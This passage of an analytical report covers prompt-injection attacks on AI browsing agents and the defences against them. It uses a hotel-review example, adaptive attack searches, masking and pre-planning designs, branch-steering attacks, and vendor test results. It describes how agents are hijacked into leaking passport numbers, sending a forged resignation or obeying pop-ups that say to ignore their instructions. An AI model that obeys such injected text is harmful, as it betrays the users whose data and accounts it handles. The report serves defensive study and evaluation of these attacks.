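| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

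The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. With any of the three Gemini Flash models as the attacker, the swarm never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. As the attacker, Argon was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a source of data that the user's task needed, a tactic closely related to the false prerequisite. A model that resists today's attackers may therefore do worse against attacks written by the next generation of models.

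The researchers switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models. On the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 2025 search succeeded in every scenario, and half of its successes took about 13 queries or fewer. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 *AgentDojo* scenarios within 25 queries. Because the attackers differ, this is only a rough sign of progress.

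He and colleagues report a more hopeful result for training. They suspected that automated attackers keep reusing a few tricks, so a model learns little from training on thousands of their attacks. In a preliminary test, one attack program succeeded against Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the training tasks and another on 33.39%. But reinforcement learning on the first program's attacks produced the weaker defence, with a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% after training on the second program's attacks.

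Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new strategies:

reward = Φ × (1 − ES)

Φ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and ES measures from 0 to 1 how well the strategies already found explain the new text, so a reworded copy of an old attack scores close to zero. After three models were trained on the resulting attacks, attacks that adapt through repeated queries succeeded against them between 0% and 10% of the time on *AgentDojo*, and the models' utility stayed close to that of the untrained versions. These success rates are much lower than those the 2025 search achieved against Meta-SecAlign. But the test was preliminary, and a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks. The swarm results suggest that a stronger attacker could succeed more often.

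Such claims are hard to check independently. Kurakin and colleagues note that most groups withhold their attack code and attacker models for fear of misuse. The one open attack program they found succeeded in only 2 of the 80 scenarios, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate the strength of their defence.

Another test suggests that checks written in ordinary code may withstand adaptive attacks better than a model's own resistance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked, while a program that checked the replies before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result may not extend to tool calls, because judging a tool call is harder than recognising a known secret.

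### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

A search that tries 800 texts may exaggerate the danger, because few attackers can watch an agent respond 800 times. The rates also measure different things. With a fixed attack, the rate counts single attempts. With a search, it counts scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeded would be

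1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 1% and *k* = 200, the chance of at least one success is already 87%, even if the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Real attempts on one scenario are not independent, so the formula only illustrates the effect. A 95% success rate means that a persistent attacker will probably find a text that works, not that 95 of every 100 travellers who send an agent to the page will lose their passport numbers.

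The tests also favoured the attacker in other ways. The search fitted each text to one particular user task, while the hotel reviewer doesn't know what the next traveller will ask for. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning, and the search had access to the detectors' confidence. Kurakin and colleagues found that such feedback helps. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the swarm beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries in 8% of scenarios when it had access to Argon's reasoning, and in none when it didn't. Commercial services can also limit queries or detect hundreds of failed attacks from one account.

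But many attacks needed far fewer than 800 queries. The median successful search took 14 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting or sandwiching, and 37 on Meta-SecAlign with either defence. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to produce a highly successful attack text for Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, and it worked in conversations that the attack program had never seen. TAP usually took a few thousand queries, but an attacker can run them in advance on their own account and then post only the finished review.

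Nasr and colleagues chose not to consider the attacker's effort, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if an attacker can beat it with a day of rented computing. That is the right standard for any claim to have solved prompt injection. A developer who wants to reduce losses also needs to know how much effort an attack takes, since raising the typical number of queries from 14 to several hundred would give a monitoring system more chances to catch the attack.

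The swarm study reports success at several budgets, which serves both purposes. A single rate is hard to interpret without a budget. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that looks for the cause of each tool call, gives its attacker 200 evaluations and a description of the defence.

### Structural defences outside these tests

Neither *The Attacker Moves Second* nor the 2025 studies of Gemini and of small agents tested masking or tested token-level escaping by itself, so the defence failures they report don't show that all structural defences fail. The Gemini and small-agent studies did test paraphrasing, a form of sanitising, and adaptive attacks beat it in both.

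Escaping would probably not have changed the main results, because an injection that relies on a false prerequisite doesn't need a role marker, and on some models a search can find substitutes for role markers.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The attack would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios, where the page does not influence which tools the agent uses. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the plan depends partly on the data.

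To defeat masking, an adaptive attacker would have to get text into a part of the page that the software treats as trusted, or influence the agent through the information the software still passes to it.

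## Can a page's structure be used to keep untrusted text away from a browsing agent?

A model that never reads the passport request can't obey it, however well the attacker words it. Masking therefore tries to hide the review while leaving the reserve button beside it visible. Two designs from July 2026 use the page's structure to tell the review from the button, one with the website's help and one without.

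### What the agent receives

In outline, the hotel page's DOM, its tree of elements, might look like this:

```
page
    site menu
        account settings
    hotel
        name, photographs, price, cancellation terms
        button "Reserve"
    section "Guest reviews"
        review 1
        review 2
        ...
    advertisement
```

An agent may receive this tree's HTML, the accessibility tree or a screenshot, and all three include the reviews. The HTML also contains programmers' comments, which the browser never displays. The accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers, drops those comments and most of the styling but keeps some text that never appears on the screen, such as descriptions of photographs. A screenshot contains only the pixels the browser displays, so software that removes part of it has to use the DOM to find where each element is.

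An agent that works through an API can plan without reading anything written by a stranger, because a developer has described its tools. A tool for sending email, for example, has named fields for the recipient, the subject and the text. On the web, an agent has to read the page to find out what it can do. A command to click element 101 might buy something, send a private message or reset a password, depending on the page. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls this the web entanglement problem. A defence also has to read the page to work out which parts to trust, which exposes it to the attacker's text. Sorting content by the website that sent it, as Chrome does, helps with embedded advertisements but not with reviews on a booking site, because the booking site sends those itself.

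### Stripping comments and hidden text

The simplest way to clean a page by its structure is to delete whatever a human visitor couldn't see. Software can remove HTML comments, text that the page's styling hides, text in the same colour as its background, and zero-width characters. This would stop many attacks like the early one on Edge's sidebar, where the user couldn't see the instructions. It takes little computation and needs no model, but it has to keep the invisible labels that an agent uses to learn what an icon button does.

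This kind of cleaning doesn't remove the passport request, because the request is visible. Visibility indicates only whether a person could have noticed the text, and guest reviews are supposed to be visible.

Removing visible injections reliably is much harder. Villa and Tan argue that a filter could provably catch every visible injection only by removing everything users write.

### Masking what strangers wrote

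Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), a design by Nikolić and colleagues, uses a page's structure to hide untrusted text from a browsing agent. The website's owner marks every element whose content they can't vouch for. When the page loads, a script hides each one behind a labelled placeholder, such as "review:2". The script also masks untrusted content that the page adds later. The agent still sees the menus, prices, buttons and layout. It can click a placeholder that works as a link, but clicking doesn't reveal the hidden text.

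The owner can mark every review on a site with a single CSS selector, which is a pattern that matches elements by their tag, class or other attributes. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed 15 to 30 selectors per site.

Some tasks depend on the hidden text. For these, the agent can consult a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but has no tools and can return only a typed answer:

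1. The agent names one masked element, asks a question about it and chooses the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list.
2. For a number, the agent also sets a minimum and a maximum. For a list, it writes out the options, at most ten.
3. The quarantined model reads that element alone and answers.
4. The software discards the model's reasoning and passes on the answer only if it has the right type.

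The agent can query each element at most five times per task. This limit and a rule in its prompt keep it from extracting hidden text letter by letter.

Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker whose text reaches a model controls everything that model writes. Even then, the attacker can only choose among answers the agent has allowed. Five questions with ten options each have 100,000 possible sets of answers, or about 17 bits of information, and the agent's questions determine what each answer means. Unlike a free-text field in JSON, a typed answer can't carry the injection itself.

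This gives a guarantee about control flow. As long as the labels are correct, no sentence from an untrusted part of the page reaches the acting model, so the model cannot follow instructions written there.

### The hotel page with its reviews masked

Suppose the booking site marks its guest reviews as untrusted. The travel agent sees the hotel's name, the price, the cancellation terms, the reserve button and a placeholder for each of the twelve reviews. The traveller wants a quiet hotel, so for each review the agent asks whether the guest found the rooms quiet, found them noisy or didn't mention noise.

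When the quarantined model reads the malicious review, it may well try to comply with the passport request. But it can't send a message, and the agent will accept only one of the three answers it listed. The worst result is a wrong answer about noise. The agent then counts the answers and reserves the room.

The real Booking.com would have to mask more than the reviews. Property owners supply the hotel names, descriptions and photographs, so the site can't vouch for those either. A placeholder would also replace the hotel's note about late arrivals. The agent could ask whether the hotel wants late guests to enter an arrival time, but only if it thought to. An arrival-time field in the site's own reservation form might prompt it to ask.

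If the traveller wanted to know what guests said about the breakfast, a typed answer wouldn't be much use. UCM lets the agent declare such a task unsolvable and then request an answer in free text. The user sees the agent's question, the hidden text and the proposed answer, and must approve the answer before the agent can read it. For these tasks, security depends on how carefully the user checks.

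### What masking costs and what it stopped

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a forum, an email service and a travel booking site, with ten tasks on each. Half of the tasks needed untrusted content. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, whether or not the tasks needed untrusted content. Masking multiplied the median cost per task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, apparently because the agent had less clutter to look through.

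Websites built for a test may be tidier than real ones, so the researchers also masked GitLab and tested the agents on 41 kinds of task from *WebArena*. The agents solved most of them but gave up on four kinds, all of which required free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. When a user could approve free-text answers, the masked agents did as well as the undefended ones.

None of these tests included attacks, because the researchers reasoned that masking keeps the text from the agent whether or not it is malicious. As a check, they ran *WASP*'s attacks on GitLab. The originals no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers changed the user's task to make the agent read the poisoned text, and had an attacker model use the agent's reasoning to rewrite failed attacks up to five times. On Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate was 17% with no defence, 8% with *WASP*'s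 own prompt defence and 0% with masking.

The test used only 12 attacker goals, so 17% is about two successful attacks. The rewriting also seems to have targeted the agent itself, not the masked system. The test is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the main reason to expect masking to work is that the injection cannot reach the acting model.

### Inferring trust from an element's ancestors

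Prismata works without labels from the website by using the path from the top of the page's tree to a given button. This path usually passes only through parts that the site's developers wrote. In the outline above, it runs from the page to the hotel section to the reserve button. A model given this path and the user's task can judge, without reading any reviews, whether the task requires the button.

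Prismata uses language models for three separate decisions:

- The *action gate* considers each button, link and form field. A model receives the user's task and the element's path, and decides whether the task requires that element.
- The *parser* works out who supplied each part of the page: the site's developers, a user, a business that the site hosts, or an outside source such as an advertiser. It starts at the top of the tree and moves down one layer at a time.
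- The *policy model* sees only the user's task and decides which of these sources the agent needs.

Prismata's parser takes its rule from K. J. Biba's 1977 model of data integrity, which forbids a process from reading data less trustworthy than itself ("no read down") or altering data more trustworthy than itself ("no write up"). The parser labels each element by looking only at that element and its ancestors, with everything below and beside it hidden. It fixes each label before looking at the next layer, and an element can never be trusted more than its parent. For example, when the parser reaches the heading "Guest reviews", it can label everything underneath as user content without reading it.

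Ordinary code then enforces the result. It removes content the task doesn't need and makes the rest of the untrusted content read-only. For each element *e*, the agent gets the lower of the two permissions:

permission(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), parser(*e*))

An attacker would therefore have to mislead both models to get a forbidden button enabled. The attacker's text would need to be on the path to that button, with no heading or other sign of untrusted content above it.

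Villa and Tan checked how often this happens on real websites. They found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content in 5,664 pages, and 1,086 of these (1.2%) had something to click or fill in beneath them. Only 94 of the 1,086 (0.10% of all the pieces) had no warning sign first, and 79 of the 94 were ordinary links. The figures are encouraging, but language models did the annotation. An average over pieces of content also understates the risk, because attackers can look for a site with one of the exceptions.

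On the hotel page, Prismata would probably keep the reviews, because the traveller asked for a quiet hotel and the reviews discuss noise. The agent would then read the passport request, which UCM would have hidden. Prismata would instead disable the buttons for messages and account settings, which the traveller's task doesn't need. But the agent has a separate tool for sending messages, and Prismata checks only actions on the page. That tool would need its own check to stop the agent from emailing the passport number.

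### How Prismata did against attacks

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on *WebArena* with an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacks were pop-ups that looked like advertisements, and an attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

| Pop-up | ASR without | ASR with | Tasks completed without | Tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
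| Claims the task is complete | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

On average, Prismata cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. However, pop-up advertisements are an easy case, because hardly any task requires them and Prismata can remove them. An injection inside a review that the agent has to read would be a harder test. *WASP* comes closer to this, but the undefended agent followed only 1 of the 42 attacks, so there was little for Prismata to prevent.

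The adaptive tests used 20 tasks. The three attacks succeeded in 100%, 65% and 85% of cases without Prismata, and in none with it. Villa and Tan say they consider attackers who target the labelling models over several rounds, but they hardly describe how they adapted these attacks. Twenty failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The search programs that beat other defences could try hundreds of texts on each scenario.

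Labelling every page takes many model calls. Across 20 tasks, Prismata raised the total cost from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused many earlier labels. The models' total running time grew about two and a half times, though some calls ran at the same time. Prismata also handles only text, so an agent that works from screenshots would need a different version.

### Fixing the plan before reading the page

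With UCM or Prismata, the agent still looks at each page before deciding what to do next. Dual-LLM designs such as CaMeL instead have a model plan the whole task before any model reads untrusted content. CaMeL's interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, also tracks where each value came from and checks it against security policies before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in *AgentDojo*.

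*AgentDojo* gives the planner a list of tools with known effects. A browsing agent has no such list, since it can't know what a page looks like before opening it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL through single-shot planning, in which the planner writes a complete program with branches for everything the page might show. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and another quarantined model checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

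Such plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches for *AgentDojo*, but 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches for computer tasks. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the method kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, though it improved some smaller ones.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, give the planner a documented list of each website's operations. Their agent, Baya, has a model write a Python program from this list and test it on simulated responses, without access to the live site. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. If the program fails, the model receives only a restricted error message and can revise the program up to three times.

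Baya completed 77.8% of 581 *WebArena* tasks, compared with 66.7% for a step-by-step agent that could use the same operations and 55.1% for one that had only a browser. Planning ahead therefore didn't make the agent less useful overall, but the researchers had to build each site's list of operations by hand. The test forum's own API, for example, had only 16 operations, enough for about a third of the forum's tasks, so the researchers wrote browser scripts for the missing operations.

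An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026), found that all *WebArena* tasks suit this approach, and that 81% need no language model while the program runs. These results may not hold for everyday requests, because *WebArena* tasks mostly state what to do. Wang and colleagues criticised benchmarks with this feature for favouring defences that ignore page content. No program written in advance can carry out a request to follow whatever instructions are in an email. The hotel's late-arrival note is easier to handle, because the planner can include a branch for it if the list of operations includes an arrival time.

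Chow and colleagues also compared Baya with UCM on 154 GitLab tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table also includes the average cost and time per task from their wider measurements, which cover only GitLab for UCM.

| Agent | GitLab tasks completed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 64.9% | $0.16 | 60 s |
| Browser and API | 77.3% | $0.34 | 87 s |
| UCM | 75.3% | $4.01 | 469 s |
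| Baya | 92.9% | $0.70 | 327 s |

By these figures, UCM costs about 25 times as much as an undefended browser agent, while Nikolić and colleagues put the increase at 1.84 times or less. The lower figure is the better estimate of what masking itself adds, because Nikolić and colleagues compared medians for the same agent with and without masking. Chow and colleagues compared averages for two different agents, one limited to 30 steps and the other to 120.

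Neither UCM nor Baya followed any of the 48 *WASP* attacks on GitLab, but with this model the undefended agents didn't either. Across all the models and both *WASP* sites, the step-by-step agents started to follow 25.5% of attacks when they had only a browser and 16.2% when they also had the API. They completed the attacker's goal in at most 5.6% of cases in any test, so Baya's 0% rate is a smaller improvement than the 25.5% and 16.2% figures suggest.

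### Wrong labels and dishonest websites

UCM's guarantee holds only if every untrusted element is labelled correctly. To test the effect of one mistake, Nikolić and colleagues marked the GitLab issue description, where *WASP* puts its attacks, as trusted. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for the prompt defence. The researchers suggest that the agent still resisted most attacks because its prompt warned about malicious web content. Once the agent can read the untrusted text, it depends on this kind of instruction, which adaptive attackers usually get around.

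Mistakes are more likely on websites whose owners don't provide labels. For these, Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the selectors. To keep an injection from influencing the labels, the software first replaced each piece of text on the page with its length and anonymised the web addresses. The model worked from what remained, such as tags, class names and the nesting of elements, and had three rounds to find everything.

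Measured against human labels, the model missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab. The researchers describe these miss rates as low. They may be low enough to reduce attacks, but they don't guarantee protection, because an attacker needs only one unmasked place to write. The model also masked some harmless elements, which could make the agent less useful.

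Prismata uses models to label the pages of every site. A human expert labelled 20 pages for comparison with six models. For each model, the expert's labels also allowed more than 93% of the elements that the model left available to the agent. Villa and Tan point out that an average like this can hide a mistake on the one element an attack needs.

A dishonest website is a bigger problem for masking, since its owner can put the passport request in a part of the page marked as trusted. Nikolić and colleagues assume that site owners are honest. They argue that visiting a malicious site is unsafe anyway, and that about half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of them run by established organisations. A browser could use masking on a list of trusted sites and weaker defences elsewhere. The list would cover the booking site, but probably not a small Lisbon hotel's website.

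Prismata and Baya also assume that the site is benign. Single-shot planning depends less on this assumption because its planner never sees a page, so a hostile site can't add a step to the plan. The site can still mislead the model that reads the screen. Masking and Prismata rely on the site to prevent cross-site scripting, which could let a reviewer run code that rewrites the page.

### False answers of the right type

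An agent can still have false information even when its control flow is guaranteed. UCM processes each review separately in a fresh context, so the malicious reviewer can falsify only one of the twelve answers about noise. One false answer hardly matters if the agent goes by the majority, but it is enough to eliminate a competitor if the agent rejects any hotel where a guest complained of noise.

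An attacker can do more when the agent has to pick one item out of several. Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for ways to harm GitLab users, assuming that an attacker controlled every typed answer. Most of the attacks it found only made tasks fail, but two threatened security. In one, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project. The project names are masked, so the agent asks whether each project is the right one and stops at the first yes. The attacker supplies a false yes for their own project, and the agent invites the colleague there. In the other, the attacker registers a username similar to the intended person's, and the agent gives the attacker access instead. The researchers suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

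Plans written in advance have the same weakness. Foerster and colleagues call the attack "branch steering", because false data makes the agent follow a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. For example, many plans include a step that closes a cookie banner. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake banner, the vision model classifies it as real, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website. The researchers considered two safeguards, comparing the screenshot with the DOM and checking the first model's output with a second model, and designed attacks to expose the limits of each.

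*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a dual-LLM agent that planned in advance, counting only the cases that both agents could run. Fixing the plan therefore gave little protection against them.

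Zingrillo and colleagues' own design, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits set which websites the agent may contact and, if an approved description of the site exists, which operations it may perform and what values it may enter. Software checks the web requests that clicks produce, because a click alone doesn't show what it will do. COBRA reduced the attack success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the dual-LLM agent's utility. An attack counted as successful only if a harmful action broke the limits in force, so the result shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but not that those limits are always right.

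Such limits could restrict the traveller's agent to the booking site, two nights in May and a price of at most 150 euros. The agent couldn't use them to find out which hotel is quiet, because that information comes only from guests. COBRA asks the user for any security-critical value that it can't get from a trusted source, so if it treated the choice of hotel as security-critical, the traveller would have to choose herself.

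## What do the makers of browser agents rely on, and what do their tests show?

For the browser agents they have released, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rely on training, on other models that check inputs or outputs, and on limits to what a hijacked agent could do. The model that acts in these agents can read the page, whereas masking and fixed plans would keep the hotel review away from it.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

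In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the model views web pages and clicks and types as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find injections before criminals do. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent to ignore the injections the attacker finds, and ITPro quotes the company as saying it gives priority to those that still fool the current agent.

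eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which the attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. The agent was asked to draft an out-of-office reply, but it read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the next version of Atlas directly against such attacks. Like the instruction hierarchy, this defence is a trained rule, with a steady supply of new examples.

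One demonstration can't show how often the retrained agent still fails. Training may also protect an agent only against the attack routes it covers. For example, Gemini's training on email injections left it open to attacks through the calendar. OpenAI's method therefore depends on its own attacker finding a route before anyone else does.

In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The NCSC published a similar warning in the same month.

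Atlas also has two features that limit the damage from an injection, described in an earlier Fortune article (2025). In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's account credentials. This would keep it from reaching the traveller's saved passport number, but also from using her saved details to reserve the room. Watch Mode is meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent is on a sensitive site, so it works only if she notices that something is wrong.

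The same article describes an attack in which a user hid a "copy to clipboard" action in a button on a web page. When the agent clicked the button, the page could replace what was on the clipboard with a malicious link, which the person using the agent might later paste. Training a model to ignore instructions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent only has to click the button.

### Google's critic and site limits

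Google gave Chrome's agent two new protections. The first, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that checks the agent's actions. Google Cloud describes it as partly inspired by CaMeL. From the account in 9to5Google, it works roughly as follows:

1. The planning model proposes an action.
2. The critic receives a description of the action, but no unfiltered content from the web, and judges whether the action serves the user's goal.
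3. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and the planning model makes a new plan.
4. After repeated failures, control returns to the user.

The critic is given only the agent's proposal to email an unknown address and the user's goal of getting a hotel room, not the passport request, so it would probably veto the email. The detector that held up best in the Gemini 2.0 tests used the same idea.

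However, the critic wouldn't stop a false review from leading the agent to reserve the attacker's hotel, because the traveller asked it to reserve a hotel. Like that detector, the critic might block the agent from entering a late arrival time.

The second protection limits the agent to origins (roughly, websites as the browser identifies them) relevant to the task. This limit should stop the agent if the passport request tells it to enter the number on the attacker's own site. But the guest reviews come from the booking site's origin, so the agent still reads them and could still send the number through a message form on that site.

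### Anthropic's two layers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model in July, describes two layers of protection for its agents. Prompt injection probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier checks the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Some products offer both together as "auto mode".

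Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently, because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But if the same 10% fooled both layers, the second would stop no additional attacks. Checking at different points makes such overlap less likely, but a request that looks like a routine part of the task might still fool both, since neither the text nor the action would seem unusual.

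Sorted by what they change, the companies' measures are mostly outside the two families of defence:

| Measure | Company | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks from an automated attacker | OpenAI | Instruction-based (trained) |
| Logged-out mode | OpenAI | Neither: limits the agent's privileges |
| Watch Mode | OpenAI | Neither: relies on the user |
| User Alignment Critic | Google | Neither: checks proposed actions |
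| Limits on origins | Google | Partly structural: also limits actions |
| Prompt injection probes | Anthropic | Detection: structural if the software removes what they flag |
| Classifier on tool calls | Anthropic | Neither: checks proposed actions |

The limit on origins is partly structural because it can keep a whole website's text from the acting model. Unlike masking, none of these measures separates the reviews from the rest of the hotel page.

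### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser environments that it had kept out of training. Professional red-teamers, people hired to attack a system, supplied the injections, which appeared in screenshots or in the text of the page. A program checked whether each attack had worked. The attacker had ten attempts per environment.

The models ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, first with no safeguards and then with auto mode. The first condition exists only for testing, because Cowork always uses at least the probes. These are the Anthropic results for models that reason before acting:

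| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But a more capable model isn't always more resistant. Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Resistance also doesn't carry over from one kind of work to another. In coding environments, with a different attacker, only 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded.

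Reasoning had no consistent effect either. With it switched off, Opus 4.8's rate fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser but rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding. To know how a model will do in a browser, a developer therefore has to test it there, with the settings the product will use.

The zeros for auto mode are impressive, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate for attacks could be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic selected the scenarios by hand, so that figure is only a rough guide. The browser results also don't include a measure of utility, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls may block some that the user wanted.

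Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, but doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against Opus 5 or auto mode. In the coding test, the attack program had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones in the same scenarios. An attacker who practised on the current model with its safeguards on might do better. Anthropic points out that in other ways the tests favour the attacker, who knows the scenarios in advance and doesn't risk detection when an attempt fails.

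### From one attempt to many

A 1% success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts and 63.4% in 100.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If an attack instead always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has broken only one of them.

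Anthropic's card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken, so readers can check the assumption. The table also includes two results from benchmarks by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, comes from the same card, and the result for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

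| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 10 | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 97.7% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

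The formula's prediction is too high in every row, probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Ten attempts on an easy scenario may produce several successes but count as only one broken scenario. In the browser, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, four times as many as the 12 against Sonnet 5, but the number of scenarios broken was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5.

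Repeated attempts still make an attack much more likely to succeed. Opus 4.5 resisted a single attack more than 95% of the time, but attacks succeeded in a third of cases within 10 attempts and in nearly two thirds within 100. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success would rise with practice.

An attacker can also leave one text where many agents will read it. If 10,000 AI travel agents read the hotel review and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, an average of 100 travellers will have their passport numbers stolen, whether or not the agents fail independently. But if the agents all run on the same model, they may tend to fail together, so the actual number could be close to zero or far above 100.

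### Comparing the companies' models

Comparing developers is harder, because they don't publish the same test results. VentureBeat compared their safety documents from around the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic had tested injections in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google's model card and safety report for Gemini 3 had no injection results.

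The Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 covers models from several companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. People competed to find injections in 28 scenarios, which covered coding, tool use and computer use through a graphical interface. The benchmark uses a static set of 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

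An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, ran the comparison, so it had an interest in the outcome. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead.

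Anthropic has released stronger models since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on this benchmark up to then. Opus 5.5 was released three weeks later, and its *System Card* (2026) shows it matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test reported. According to the launch page, as quoted in Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), Opus 5.5 ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark.

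Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters points out that a web page reaches the model labelled as a tool result, while pasted text is labelled as the user's. The regression may mean that Opus 5.5 relies more on these labels, though other causes are possible. If the traveller pasted the guest reviews into the chat herself, the passport request would reach the agent labelled as part of her own message.

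Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it worked through a graphical interface, as many browser agents do.

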